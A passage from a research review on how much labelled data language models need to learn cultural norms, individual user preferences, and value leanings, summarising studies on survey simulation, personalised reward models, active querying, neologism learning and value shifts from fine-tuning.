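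Answering survey questions and judging everyday situations may also draw on different knowledge. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value questionnaires and answers about concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in those situations. A model could therefore have learned how important family is to Koreans in general without learning what a Korean would think of a son who skips a family dinner to finish work.

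The two teams also elicited answers differently. Mahbub and colleagues gave the assistant labelled examples about each country, while Eriksson and colleagues gave only the society's name. Mahbub and colleagues also tried giving only the name, and the answers were clearly worse. Post-training may also worsen the answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports experiments that used base models to predict the opinions of American groups, because earlier work had found them better at this than assistants. Some of the errors Eriksson and colleagues found may therefore come from how they elicited the answers rather than from missing knowledge, and they say that their data cannot separate the two.

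For 16 societies, they also repeated 30 of the scenes in a language of the local survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, so the English prompts had probably failed to elicit some of what the models knew. But the size of the estimated differences grew much more than their accuracy. Claude's estimated differences doubled from 41% to 82% of the real size, while its correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

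The clearest sign of missing knowledge is that none of the four assistants reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. People in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The near-zero correlations for talking and reading a newspaper are probably missing knowledge too, because a model that merely used too narrow a range of the rating scale would still rank the societies correctly.

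Even these results are not conclusive, because the team gave the assistants no examples. A better test would put twenty of a society's real ratings in the prompt and ask the assistants to estimate the other 130. If the estimates for Algeria and Saudi Arabia then diverged in the same way as the real ratings, the assistants had represented more than their first answers showed. If they didn't, developers would probably have to teach the difference.

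### How many local labels help

The best evidence that a little local information can be enough comes from Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They turned real people's answers to ten survey questions, about matters such as religion and authority, into a short description of each person. They then had models answer other survey questions as each person would, and averaged the results to predict a country's opinion. In most cases this predicted opinion better than naming the country or describing people by age, gender and education. The largest improvements were for countries that models usually get wrong, such as Ghana.

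The predictions improved quickly with the first few people and then levelled off. Adding a person's nationality to the description made little further difference. So the models could already work out what somebody with given values would think of, say, divorce or the police, but they lacked an accurate idea of which values people in Ghana hold. Ten people's answers to ten questions amount to perhaps a few hundred bits, far less than a typical set of preference labels. The models did substantially worse when the prompt contained the same answers as raw examples instead of descriptions, and that difference can only be due to elicitation.

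Abels and colleagues caution that accurate averages don't imply accurate predictions for individuals. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that within European countries, a model's answers had an average correlation of only 0.027 with those of the people it was simulating. A simple statistical formula based on age, gender, education, income and political position reached about 0.21.

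Models seem to need more labels to learn more specific customs. Liang and colleagues collected about 31,000 preference pairs on behaviour in 22 Arab countries, half in English and half in Arabic. Norms vary widely even among these countries. In the data, alcohol is forbidden in Kuwait, acceptable in licensed restaurants in Jordan, and ordinary in most restaurants in Lebanon. Each test question was about the appropriate behaviour in one country, and some of the wrong answers were customs from other countries. The questions covered combinations of country and topic that did not appear in training.

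Training on all the pairs raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 63.3% to 67.0% in English and from 57.6% to 58.0% in Arabic. Training on only 10 to 100 examples also helped, but less than the full set. Without this training, the larger Qwen 3 32B scored 73.9% in English and 71.4% in Arabic, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% and 75.9%. Training a small model on thousands of labels thus helped less than using a larger model with broader knowledge. This would be expected if customs are largely independent of each other. For example, a label about greetings in Kuwait can show the model which country matters, but it contains no information about Kuwaiti rules on alcohol.

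The small model's written answers improved much more easily, at least in English. GPT-4o rated their cultural appropriateness at 3.41 out of 5 before training, 4.02 after training on 30 pairs per country, and 4.26 after the full set. In Arabic, 30 pairs per country made almost no difference. As with the chat answers and mathematics scores compared earlier, a model can quickly learn to sound right about a subject while still getting many facts wrong.

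Studies of other training data also suggest that labels work best on what a model already represents. *CARE* (2025) reports that a modest set of preferences from native speakers improved models that already had some cultural awareness, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, but hardly improved weaker ones. *CAReDiO* (2025) tested four earlier methods of fine-tuning on cultural data, and the best raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GlobalOpinionQA from 54.5 to 57.1. Even after such training, models can know much more about some countries than others. One fine-tuned model in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) scored 0.665 on everyday knowledge about the United States and 0.201 on Nigeria.

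Good labels may be hard to get for the least documented societies. Liang and colleagues had a language model write their pairs from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions, then asked local people to check the test pairs. The checkers kept all 329 for Egypt but only 32 of the 144 for Somalia. The team describes no such check for the training pairs, so a model trained on them may have learned many Somali customs that Somalis would not recognise.

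## Individual preferences: how much one person must tell the model

Even with exact data on how opinion divides in Ghana, a model could not predict which of two dinner suggestions a particular Ghanaian would choose. How much that person must tell the model depends on how easily a stranger could guess their choice.

Liking short answers is common. If 80% of users like them, a model that assumes so is usually right, and the others can correct it quickly. A dislike of small talk may be less common, but a model could infer it from a person's other tastes, for instance if he has already asked for bullet points and complained about long emails. Nothing else about the reader suggests an arbitrary rule like the sun-lover's, so the reader has to state it or show it through comparisons.

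### A person as a mixture of shared tastes

A separate reward model for each person would typically need thousands of that person's comparisons, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They and several other teams avoid this by assuming that people care about the same few things in different proportions. The reward model gives each reply several scores, and one person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

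r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_J φ_J(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, and each φ a score that is the same for everybody. Only the weights w belong to the individual. The probability that this person prefers reply A to reply B is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose there are only two scores, brevity and warmth. Reply A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and reply B scores 0 for brevity and 1 for warmth. Ana's weights are 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, so her reward is 3.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and she picks A 92% of the time. Ben's weights are 0.2 for brevity and 1.5 for warmth, so his reward is 0.4 for A and 1.5 for B, and he picks A only 25% of the time.

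Cara is new, so the model has no estimate of her weights. She picks A over B, so if she makes no mistakes, she values warmth less than twice as much as brevity. Then she picks a reply with a warmth of 1 over one with a brevity of 1, so she values warmth more than brevity. From these two answers, the model can predict that she would choose a brevity of 3 over a warmth of 1, although it has never shown her such a pair. It can't yet predict whether she would choose a brevity of 3 over a warmth of 2, so that is a good question to ask next.

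Shenfeld and colleagues get the shared scores by having many people judge the same pairs of replies, arranging the choices in a table with one row per person, and looking for a few patterns that reproduce most of the table. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for a reply, and learns which combinations of them best explain everybody's choices when each person has their own weights. These weights can't be negative, so representing a person who hates jokes requires a separate score for the absence of jokes.

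*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require knowing who gave which label. For each of about 550,000 pairs of replies, the method subtracts a model's internal activity on the rejected reply from its activity on the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. With a reward model of 2 billion parameters, the first direction predicted preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Later directions were more specialised, and one of them was right on 96% of the comparisons about humour, compared with 69% for the ordinary reward model.

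Luo and colleagues then set the weights using five examples from a category, such as humour or scientific rigour, and average accuracy rose from 71% to 90%. However, random directions weighted the same way reached 85%, so most of the gain came from the weighting. With only three examples, the results were unstable. The categories are also simpler than a person's preferences, which combine qualities such as humour and rigour.

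A weighted sum of shared scores can't express a taste that none of those scores tracks. If hardly anyone in the training data cares about the sun, no score will track it, however well the language model represents it. So the method's failure for one person isn't evidence that the language model must be taught that person's taste.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) adapt a language model to individual users without explicit weights. Each training example shows the model several comparisons from one user, then trains it to favour whichever of two new replies that user prefers. After training on many users, the model can infer a new user's preferences from a few choices in the prompt. The researchers call N comparisons an N-bit description of a person.

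### Results with simulated users

Few datasets contain many comparisons from each of many people, so researchers often simulate the people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results on three widely used benchmarks, all with simulated users. Two build their users from different aspects of reply quality, and the third, PersonalLLM, combines existing reward models to create them.

A few comparisons are enough for users like these. Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for long answers. After five answers from a new user, the personal reward model beat a shared one, while a model trained on that user alone needed about 25 times as much data. On a second set of simulated judgements, using more than about six shared scores helped little. With nine comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user, Bose and colleagues' method predicted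 93.3% of choices correctly when users differed greatly, compared with 86.4% for a shared model. When users were much alike, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%.

These results are roughly as expected given how the users were made. Telling 84 equally likely users apart takes 6.4 bits, or about seven error-free yes-or-no answers. PersonalLLM's users are weighted mixtures of ten reward models, so they satisfy *LoRe*'s central assumption by construction.

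In the largest test by Singh and colleagues, with 1,500 invented people, the personalised replies beat the original assistant's 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% when the model first used the comparisons to write a description of the user, and an assistant given the true description won 90.9% of the time. Nearly everything useful in the comparisons could therefore fit into a short text, as one would expect if they only identified tastes the model already represented.

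*PRISM-X* (2026) compares simulated users with human participants. The simulated users roughly reproduced the participants' average ranking of the models, but they matched individual judgements much less closely than people agree with themselves. They were also far more alike than the real users.

### Results with real people

Much of the evidence on real people comes from two datasets. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the replies of 21 models. The other contains judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, with thousands of comparisons per person but only 40 people who gave at least 50. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same two. Bose and colleagues measured how often a personal and a shared model predicted the choices of people whose data they had not used to learn the shared scores:

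| Data | Comparisons from each new person | Personal model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons from each earlier person | 50 | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons from each earlier person | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |

On PRISM, accuracy rose ten points with about four examples per person and kept rising as people gave more. On Reddit, the advantage of personalisation shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when the earlier people supplied more data, mainly because the shared model improved. Part of the apparent benefit there came from the shared model having too little data.

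The PRISM result is in doubt, because *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that terms fitted to each user did not reliably help on the same dataset. The method did recover artificial tastes planted in the data, so it can detect some personal differences. But real differences may be weaker than the planted ones, or have a form the method can't capture. Personal preferences are also hard to isolate in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely judged the same replies, so a personal weight might reflect what someone talks about as well as what they like.

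*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which a language model saw one to eight of a person's labels and predicted that person's other labels. In the control condition, the examples came from somebody else. With eight examples, accuracy on helpfulness was 52.5% using the person's own labels and 48.3% using somebody else's. On harmlessness, the figures were 50.1% and 46.0%, but a single example from the person gave no advantage. Averaged over all numbers of examples, the method did slightly worse on harmlessness than always guessing the person's most frequent label.

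Individual differences are real, even if they are small. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tests whether annotators have their own ways of explaining their labels. The researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times, which removed any personal pattern but kept the explanations the same. Of 20 features of the explanations, 15 in one dataset and 18 in another differed between annotators by more than chance would explain.

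People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that most annotators' judgements within one theme varied less than a random baseline, but the amount differed widely between annotators, with no clear division into reliable and unreliable people. This inconsistency limits how accurate any personal model can be. If people asked the same question twice give the same answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model of them can't predict more than about 89% of their answers.

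Two teams had real people judge personalised replies. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the tastes of 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons each. The volunteers then preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Singh and colleagues found that 50 people preferred the personalised reply to the original assistant's 68% of the time. Neither team compared its replies with ones optimised for average taste, which might have beaten the standard replies too. In the simulated test with 1,500 people, a model that appears to have had ordinary preference training won 72% of comparisons with the original assistant, so perhaps only the last ten points of the personalised model's win rate there came from personalisation. Singh and colleagues also used only harmless questions of the kind a recommendation service might answer, so their result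 is little evidence about moral or political views.

### Well-chosen questions

A comparison is wasted if the model could already predict the answer. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose the pair for which their estimate of the person's preference is most uncertain. With simulated users, 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports that choosing questions carefully halved the number needed, in an experiment without language models.

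Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested the idea on people. Their system, UserAlign, looks for the best reply to one question, such as what to cook for dinner:

1. A language model writes 20 varied replies, and another model turns each into a list of 64 numbers that reflect its meaning.
2. UserAlign treats the person's taste as an unknown set of weights on these numbers.
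3. It shows the person its current favourite next to the reply that could beat the favourite by the most, under any weights still possible.
4. It discards all weights that would have led to the opposite choice, and repeats the process until no other reply could be much better.

UserAlign assumes that people never make mistakes, so it needs fewer questions, but one careless answer can rule out the right weights. If no weights fit all the answers, it uses the ones that fit best.

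Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half of them played a character from a short description, and the other half followed their own taste. The table shows how often the second group preferred the system's final choice to the standard reply or picture:

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign's questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
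| Food | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Pictures | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Pictures | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so only the food result after ten comparisons comes close to a clear advantage. A reply picked at random from the 20 won about 44% of the time, so most of the improvement came from asking the person anything at all. If tastes had no structure, finding the best of 20 replies would take 19 comparisons. Ten were enough to do well because a person who likes one reply tends to like similar ones. But UserAlign treats each question separately, so a new question takes another five or ten comparisons.

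### What descriptions of a person predict

People have to answer questions about their tastes because age, gender and country predict them poorly. Singh and colleagues built their 1,500 simulated people from these three traits and had GPT-4o choose between two replies as each person would, several times over. Its choices were almost as unpredictable as coin flips, with an average entropy of 0.64 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin. The descriptions didn't mention diet, for example, so the same person might choose a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The entropy fell to 0.13 only after the team filled the gaps with invented details. This measures GPT-4o's uncertainty about fictional people, but the answers of the simulated Europeans barely correlated with those of real individuals, which suggests the same.

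Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define whose opinions to measure, not to explain why people hold them. Narrower groups don't solve the problem, because a survey may include thousands of women but only a few women over 70 of a particular religion. Estimates for that smaller group are uncertain, and a model may rely on a stereotype instead.

Self-descriptions may be more useful. Participants in PRISM wrote their own instructions for a model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that replies based on those instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time, while replies based on five comparisons beat them 76.7% of the time. But language models supplied the comparisons and judged the replies, so the difference doesn't show that people describe themselves badly.

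Data about other people helps much more when it concerns the same item. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, the majority verdict of three people matched an individual's label 77 to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model given a few of that individual's labels. The majority's score is somewhat inflated because the individual was one of the three, but other people's opinions of a reply still predicted one person's opinion of it better than that person's opinions of other replies did.

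### A new word for a taste

People can often recognise a taste that they can't describe. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed a way to turn examples of a concept into a word. A language model stores each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers add a new word, start its embedding as a copy of that of a neutral word such as "accurate", and put the new word into requests of the form "Give me a ... answer". They then train only the new word's embedding, to make replies that show the concept more probable than the model's usual replies.

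They tried this on a post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B, with 2,100 examples for each of seven simple concepts, including one-sentence answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples. It did worst on long answers, where it closed 36%.

The model could also describe what it had learned. Hewitt and colleagues asked it questions about each new word, such as what characterises the answers, and had a second model condense its replies into a description. Putting this description into the prompt in place of the new word closed 83% of the gap on average. Single-word synonyms worked much less well, and some were odd. For the new word that meant one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack", and asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from about 43 sentences to 16.

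The descriptions are good evidence that the training pointed to concepts the model already had, because plain English can only combine concepts that the model represents. The frozen weights are weaker evidence, because an embedding has enough numbers to store far more than the few bits needed to choose between known concepts. For one concept, frequent use of the word "like", the new word closed the whole gap but the description closed only 32%.

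2,100 examples is a lot just to indicate which concept is meant, and no user would supply that many. The number probably depends more on the training method and the small model than on the concepts. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, did quite well, whereas Gemma fell far short. A language model also generated the examples from short instructions, so a sentence would have been enough to convey these concepts.

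A harder concept, with no everyday name, is a reply to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference reply. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time with a new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. However, 63% of its replies to the new word were also short, and Hewitt and colleagues think the model learned part of the concept from short replies. When a reply also had to contain more numbers, the success rate fell to 24%. The new word may therefore have partly meant "short" to the model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, acknowledges that the researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

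### Preferences that would need teaching

None of these experiments found a human preference that clearly needed teaching, but they were unlikely to find one. People chose between replies or pictures that a model had produced, mostly in answer to questions any stranger could understand, and the researchers looked for preferences they could express in the model's own numbers. The personal models of Bose and colleagues still got 29% of the PRISM comparisons wrong. Those errors could come from inconsistent answers, tastes that the shared scores don't track, or something private, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these causes.

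Asking people for their reasons might show whether the model lacks facts about them or only needs to be told which of the preferences it already represents are theirs. If someone explains one choice in a sentence and the model then predicts the next ten, it only needed to be told which preference applied. If every choice takes a new explanation, as with the reader whose favourite poems remind her of her grandfather, the model lacks facts. It probably represents well what it means for a poem to remind someone of a person they loved, but it doesn't know about her grandfather. A page about him would supply those facts far better than comparisons. Typing the name of his street takes seconds, but conveying it through comparisons could take 20 or more of them.

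Distinctions that people can't put into words are harder to convey. A knitter may prefer one of two balls of wool with the same label because of how it feels, but if no text describes the difference, a language model has no way to refer to it. The closest case in the experiments is taste in pictures, for which UserAlign used a model trained on images as well as text. After 20 comparisons, people playing a character from a written description preferred UserAlign's choice 90.0% of the time, compared with 82.4% for those following their own taste. For food, after ten comparisons, the figures were 89.2% and 85.8%. Both differences could be due to chance, and people may be more consistent when they play a simple character. But a similar difference would also appear if any short description of a person leaves out some of what they like.

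## Value leanings inherited from pretraining, and how many labels it takes to shift them

Most people never tell a model what they like, so many of its answers depend on its default leanings. A base model may represent freedom and friendship equally well, but if someone asks it for the greatest thing in the world, it has to make one answer more probable than the others. Experimental results seem to conflict on how hard these leanings are to change. In some experiments, a leaning from pretraining survived training on tens or hundreds of thousands of preference labels. In others, about a hundred examples changed the values a model expressed on many topics.

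### Why a leaning can be expensive to move

Developers usually have to train a model to change what it favours when the prompt doesn't mention values, and the base model already favours some values over others. By Li and Liu's formula, if a base model is a thousand times more likely to answer "love" than "freedom", the reward for "freedom" must be higher by more than 6.9β before "freedom" becomes the more likely answer. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, any higher reward would be enough.

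Still, odds of a thousand to one amount to only about 10 bits, which ten error-free labels could supply if each concerned the choice between freedom and love. Ordinary preference labels rarely concern that choice, and mostly record which of two recipes is clearer or which program works. If one pair in a thousand involves it, developers need about 10,000 pairs to get ten relevant labels, and more if the annotators disagree.

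### "Freedom" and "Love"

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, which developers then train to output scores. It could inherit the language model's value leanings along with its knowledge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

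Their method comes from a 2025 study by several of the same researchers, who had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as the answer to a question. For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data.

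The new study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It compared the models' values using psychologists' lists of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which are about achieving one's own goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friends", which are about relationships. When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern was reversed for the worst thing. A model that ranked "love" highly only because it is a likely word would have done so for both questions, so the reversal suggests that the rankings reflect a value.

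The leaning is only relative, however, because both groups of models put more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers when the team searched the whole vocabulary. The Llama-based models' top tens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were five and zero.

The team also tested words for the five moral foundations. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness more than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models more strongly favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the result for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models differed in the same direction on both questions, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with what the models favour.

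The split between agency and communion also appeared in the language models themselves when Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns. Both the post-trained and the base versions showed it. The base versions had not been trained on preference labels, so this leaning must come from pretraining.

### The difference between two models as a reward

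Li and Liu's formula gives the effect of a known reward on a base model. The same formula can be rearranged to find the reward that would turn one model into another:

R(a) = β log [q(a) / p₀(a)] + constant

Here p₀(a) is the first model's probability for answer *a*, and q(a) is the second model's. The result is called an implicit reward because it exists even if nobody trained the second model from the first. Christian and colleagues used it to ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

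The plain formula has a drawback, which an example with invented probabilities shows. The constant is zero and β is 1:

| Answer | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log ratio | Log ratio × average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 5% | 40% | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray symbol | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

The stray symbol gets by far the highest implicit reward, although neither model would ever give it as an answer. The team therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, as shown in the last column. They checked this measure by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, the measure ranked all ten words at the top.

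They then compared the real Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain. "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" came second to last, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, and the difference generally grew with size. These comparisons used post-trained models, so some of the difference may come from the two companies' post-training.

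### Identical labels and a persistent gap

To see whether preference labels remove the leaning, the team trained its own reward models from the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both were trained with the same labels and settings, so any remaining difference had to come from the starting models. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the beginning, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then levelled off. The models had moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one scoring words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower than before, and the Llama-based one scoring "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

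The team repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The gap shrank with more pairs and nearly closed at about 100,000. But a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with Llama remained at 106,000 pairs. A gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training objective included a regulariser, a term that preserves the model's ability to write text. It may also preserve the leaning, though Christian and colleagues did not test this separately.

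The models in these training runs had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the team trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so we can't assume that shifting a leaning generally takes 100,000 labels. The test was also narrow, because it asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, which people rarely ask. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but a model might still express different values in a long answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a way to check this by comparing a model's short choices in everyday dilemmas with the values in its longer responses.

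Nobody chose these labels to change the balance between agency and communion, and nobody knows how many of them affected it. If one pair in a thousand did, about a hundred labels caused most of the shift. That would be a normal number for steering a model toward a value it already represents.

### Honesty against kindness

A leaning can also be the way a model weighs two values it favours. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a task from research on polite speech. In the task, someone asks how the cake they baked tasted, and the speaker thinks it deserves one star out of five. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight short descriptions.

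The researchers explain these choices with a formula that psychologists developed for people:

total value of a reply = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is how well the listener could work out the speaker's real opinion, and kindness is how good the reply would make the listener feel. Impression is how well the reply shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Replies with a higher total value are more probable. The researchers estimate the weights on these three values that best explain many choices. People who want to be both honest and kind often call a one-star cake "not amazing", which conveys criticism and saves face.

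Murthy and colleagues applied this to post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, for eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions increased the weight on information, and the one that emphasises harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen put more weight on information and less on impression than Llama did.

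This agrees with the reward-model experiments, where training also narrowed a difference between models early on without removing it. However, both teams started from models that their developers had already post-trained, so the remaining differences may not all come from pretraining. Murthy and colleagues also made only one pass through the training data.

### Small datasets with broad effects

One of the first attempts to change a model's values with a small dataset needed only 80 examples. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on sensitive topics, such as the position that beauty is subjective, and then fine-tuned it on questions with answers that fitted those positions. Only ten of the 80 questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed topics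 on which the model had done badly. The other 70 were on broad subjects such as history and technology.

Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, found that the fine-tuned models matched the intended positions better than the original models. The improvement was larger for larger models, as we would expect if larger models already represented the values and fine-tuning only had to select which ones to express. The fine-tuned models also did better than copies trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. But those passages weren't answers to questions, so part of the advantage could come from learning to answer in a measured tone, much as LIMA learned a style from a thousand examples.

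Fine-tuning can shift more recent models' views on topics that the training examples never mention. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The model's views then shifted the same way on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Even 50 answers to questions about workplace policy produced a leftward shift 90% as large as the shift from the left-leaning economics answers. When asked eight open questions about what it thought of various groups, the model trained on the right-leaning economics answers gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did.

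Putting five of the training examples in the prompt moved the model's answers on economics nearly as far as fine-tuning did, but had much less effect on other subjects. Prompting therefore seems to have shown the model which view to take on the topic, while fine-tuning changed its default leaning. The effect of fine-tuning was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, and it also weakened when Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of generic ones. The left-leaning model then kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one remained significantly shifted in only two of ten categories.

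One explanation is that people's opinions on different topics tend to go together. A base model trained on text by many people who want lower taxes has learned what else they tend to believe, so a few answers about taxes can move it toward their other views too. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports a related result. Training a model on survey questions about one topic, such as religion, brought its answers closer to people's opinions on nearly every other topic. Some of the questions overlap, though, because a survey on religion may also include questions about politics.

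Liu and colleagues, who trained models on a single value at a time, also found that training on one value changed how well a model followed others. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measures based on the model's internal activity when applying the values. The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in the Olmo and Qwen models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Different base models may therefore represent values in nearly the same way and still lean towards different ones.

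### Labels that concern the value

Relatively few labels can shift a model's values, yet gaps between models can persist after training. These findings are compatible, partly because the experiments measured different things. Graham and colleagues measured how far a model moved from its starting point, while Christian and colleagues measured how far apart two models were after the same training. Two models can both move a long way and still differ. The other reason is that the training data in the experiments with few labels was chosen to express a particular outlook.

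Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this second reason directly in *Value Drifts*. They post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, stopping at intervals to ask them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early, when the models learned from demonstrations. Training Llama 3 3B on one dataset raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Training it on another dataset raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach opinions, but 72% of the relevant examples in the first were neutral and 67% in the second were supportive.

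Training on two popular sets of preference labels then changed much less, although support for action on climate change rose by 20 points or more in two cases. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually took nearly the same position and differed in things like length and tone. Even a carefully chosen label therefore contains almost no information about which position on immigration is preferred.

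The team therefore created 9,453 pairs, or fewer than 900 per topic, in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) raised Llama's share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points when the labels favoured support. When the labels favoured opposition, which Llama had rarely expressed before, its answers moved only part of the way. Reinforcement learning with a reward model hardly changed the answers in either direction, because the penalty for straying from the starting model limited the change. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Shifting a value with few labels therefore requires labels that address that value, but such labels are not always enough.

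The number of relevant labels is also a poor guide to the result. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) sorted existing preference pairs by the value that only one of the two responses expressed, and trained models to favour that response. They then instructed the trained models to express the same value and counted how often each value appeared in 6,360 answers about political issues. Justice appeared in 50% of the answers after training on about 3,600 pairs, while curiosity appeared in 14% after training on about 15,800. This doesn't establish that justice is easier to bring out, because justice comes up naturally in political discussion, and people found curiosity in only about half of the sampled examples that were supposed to show it.

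The same study shows that the effect of an instruction depends on the model's earlier training. Telling a base model to express a value made no difference, and the value still appeared in fewer than 2% of its answers. Training alone raised this to 5–11%, and training combined with the instruction raised it to 19–27%. In post-trained models, the instruction alone raised it from about 3% to 16–54%, while training alone added less than two percentage points. Base models do not treat a system prompt as an instruction, so their failure to follow one is not evidence that they lack the value.

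### Stated values and actual choices

These counts of opinions and values in text don't show whether the model would act on them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction in economics between stated and revealed preferences to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when asked in general terms, and its revealed preferences are the choices it makes in concrete situations. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares the two in six models, using 14,784 actions that express particular values, and reports that they match poorly. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that the mismatch persisted even when models reasoned explicitly about their values first.

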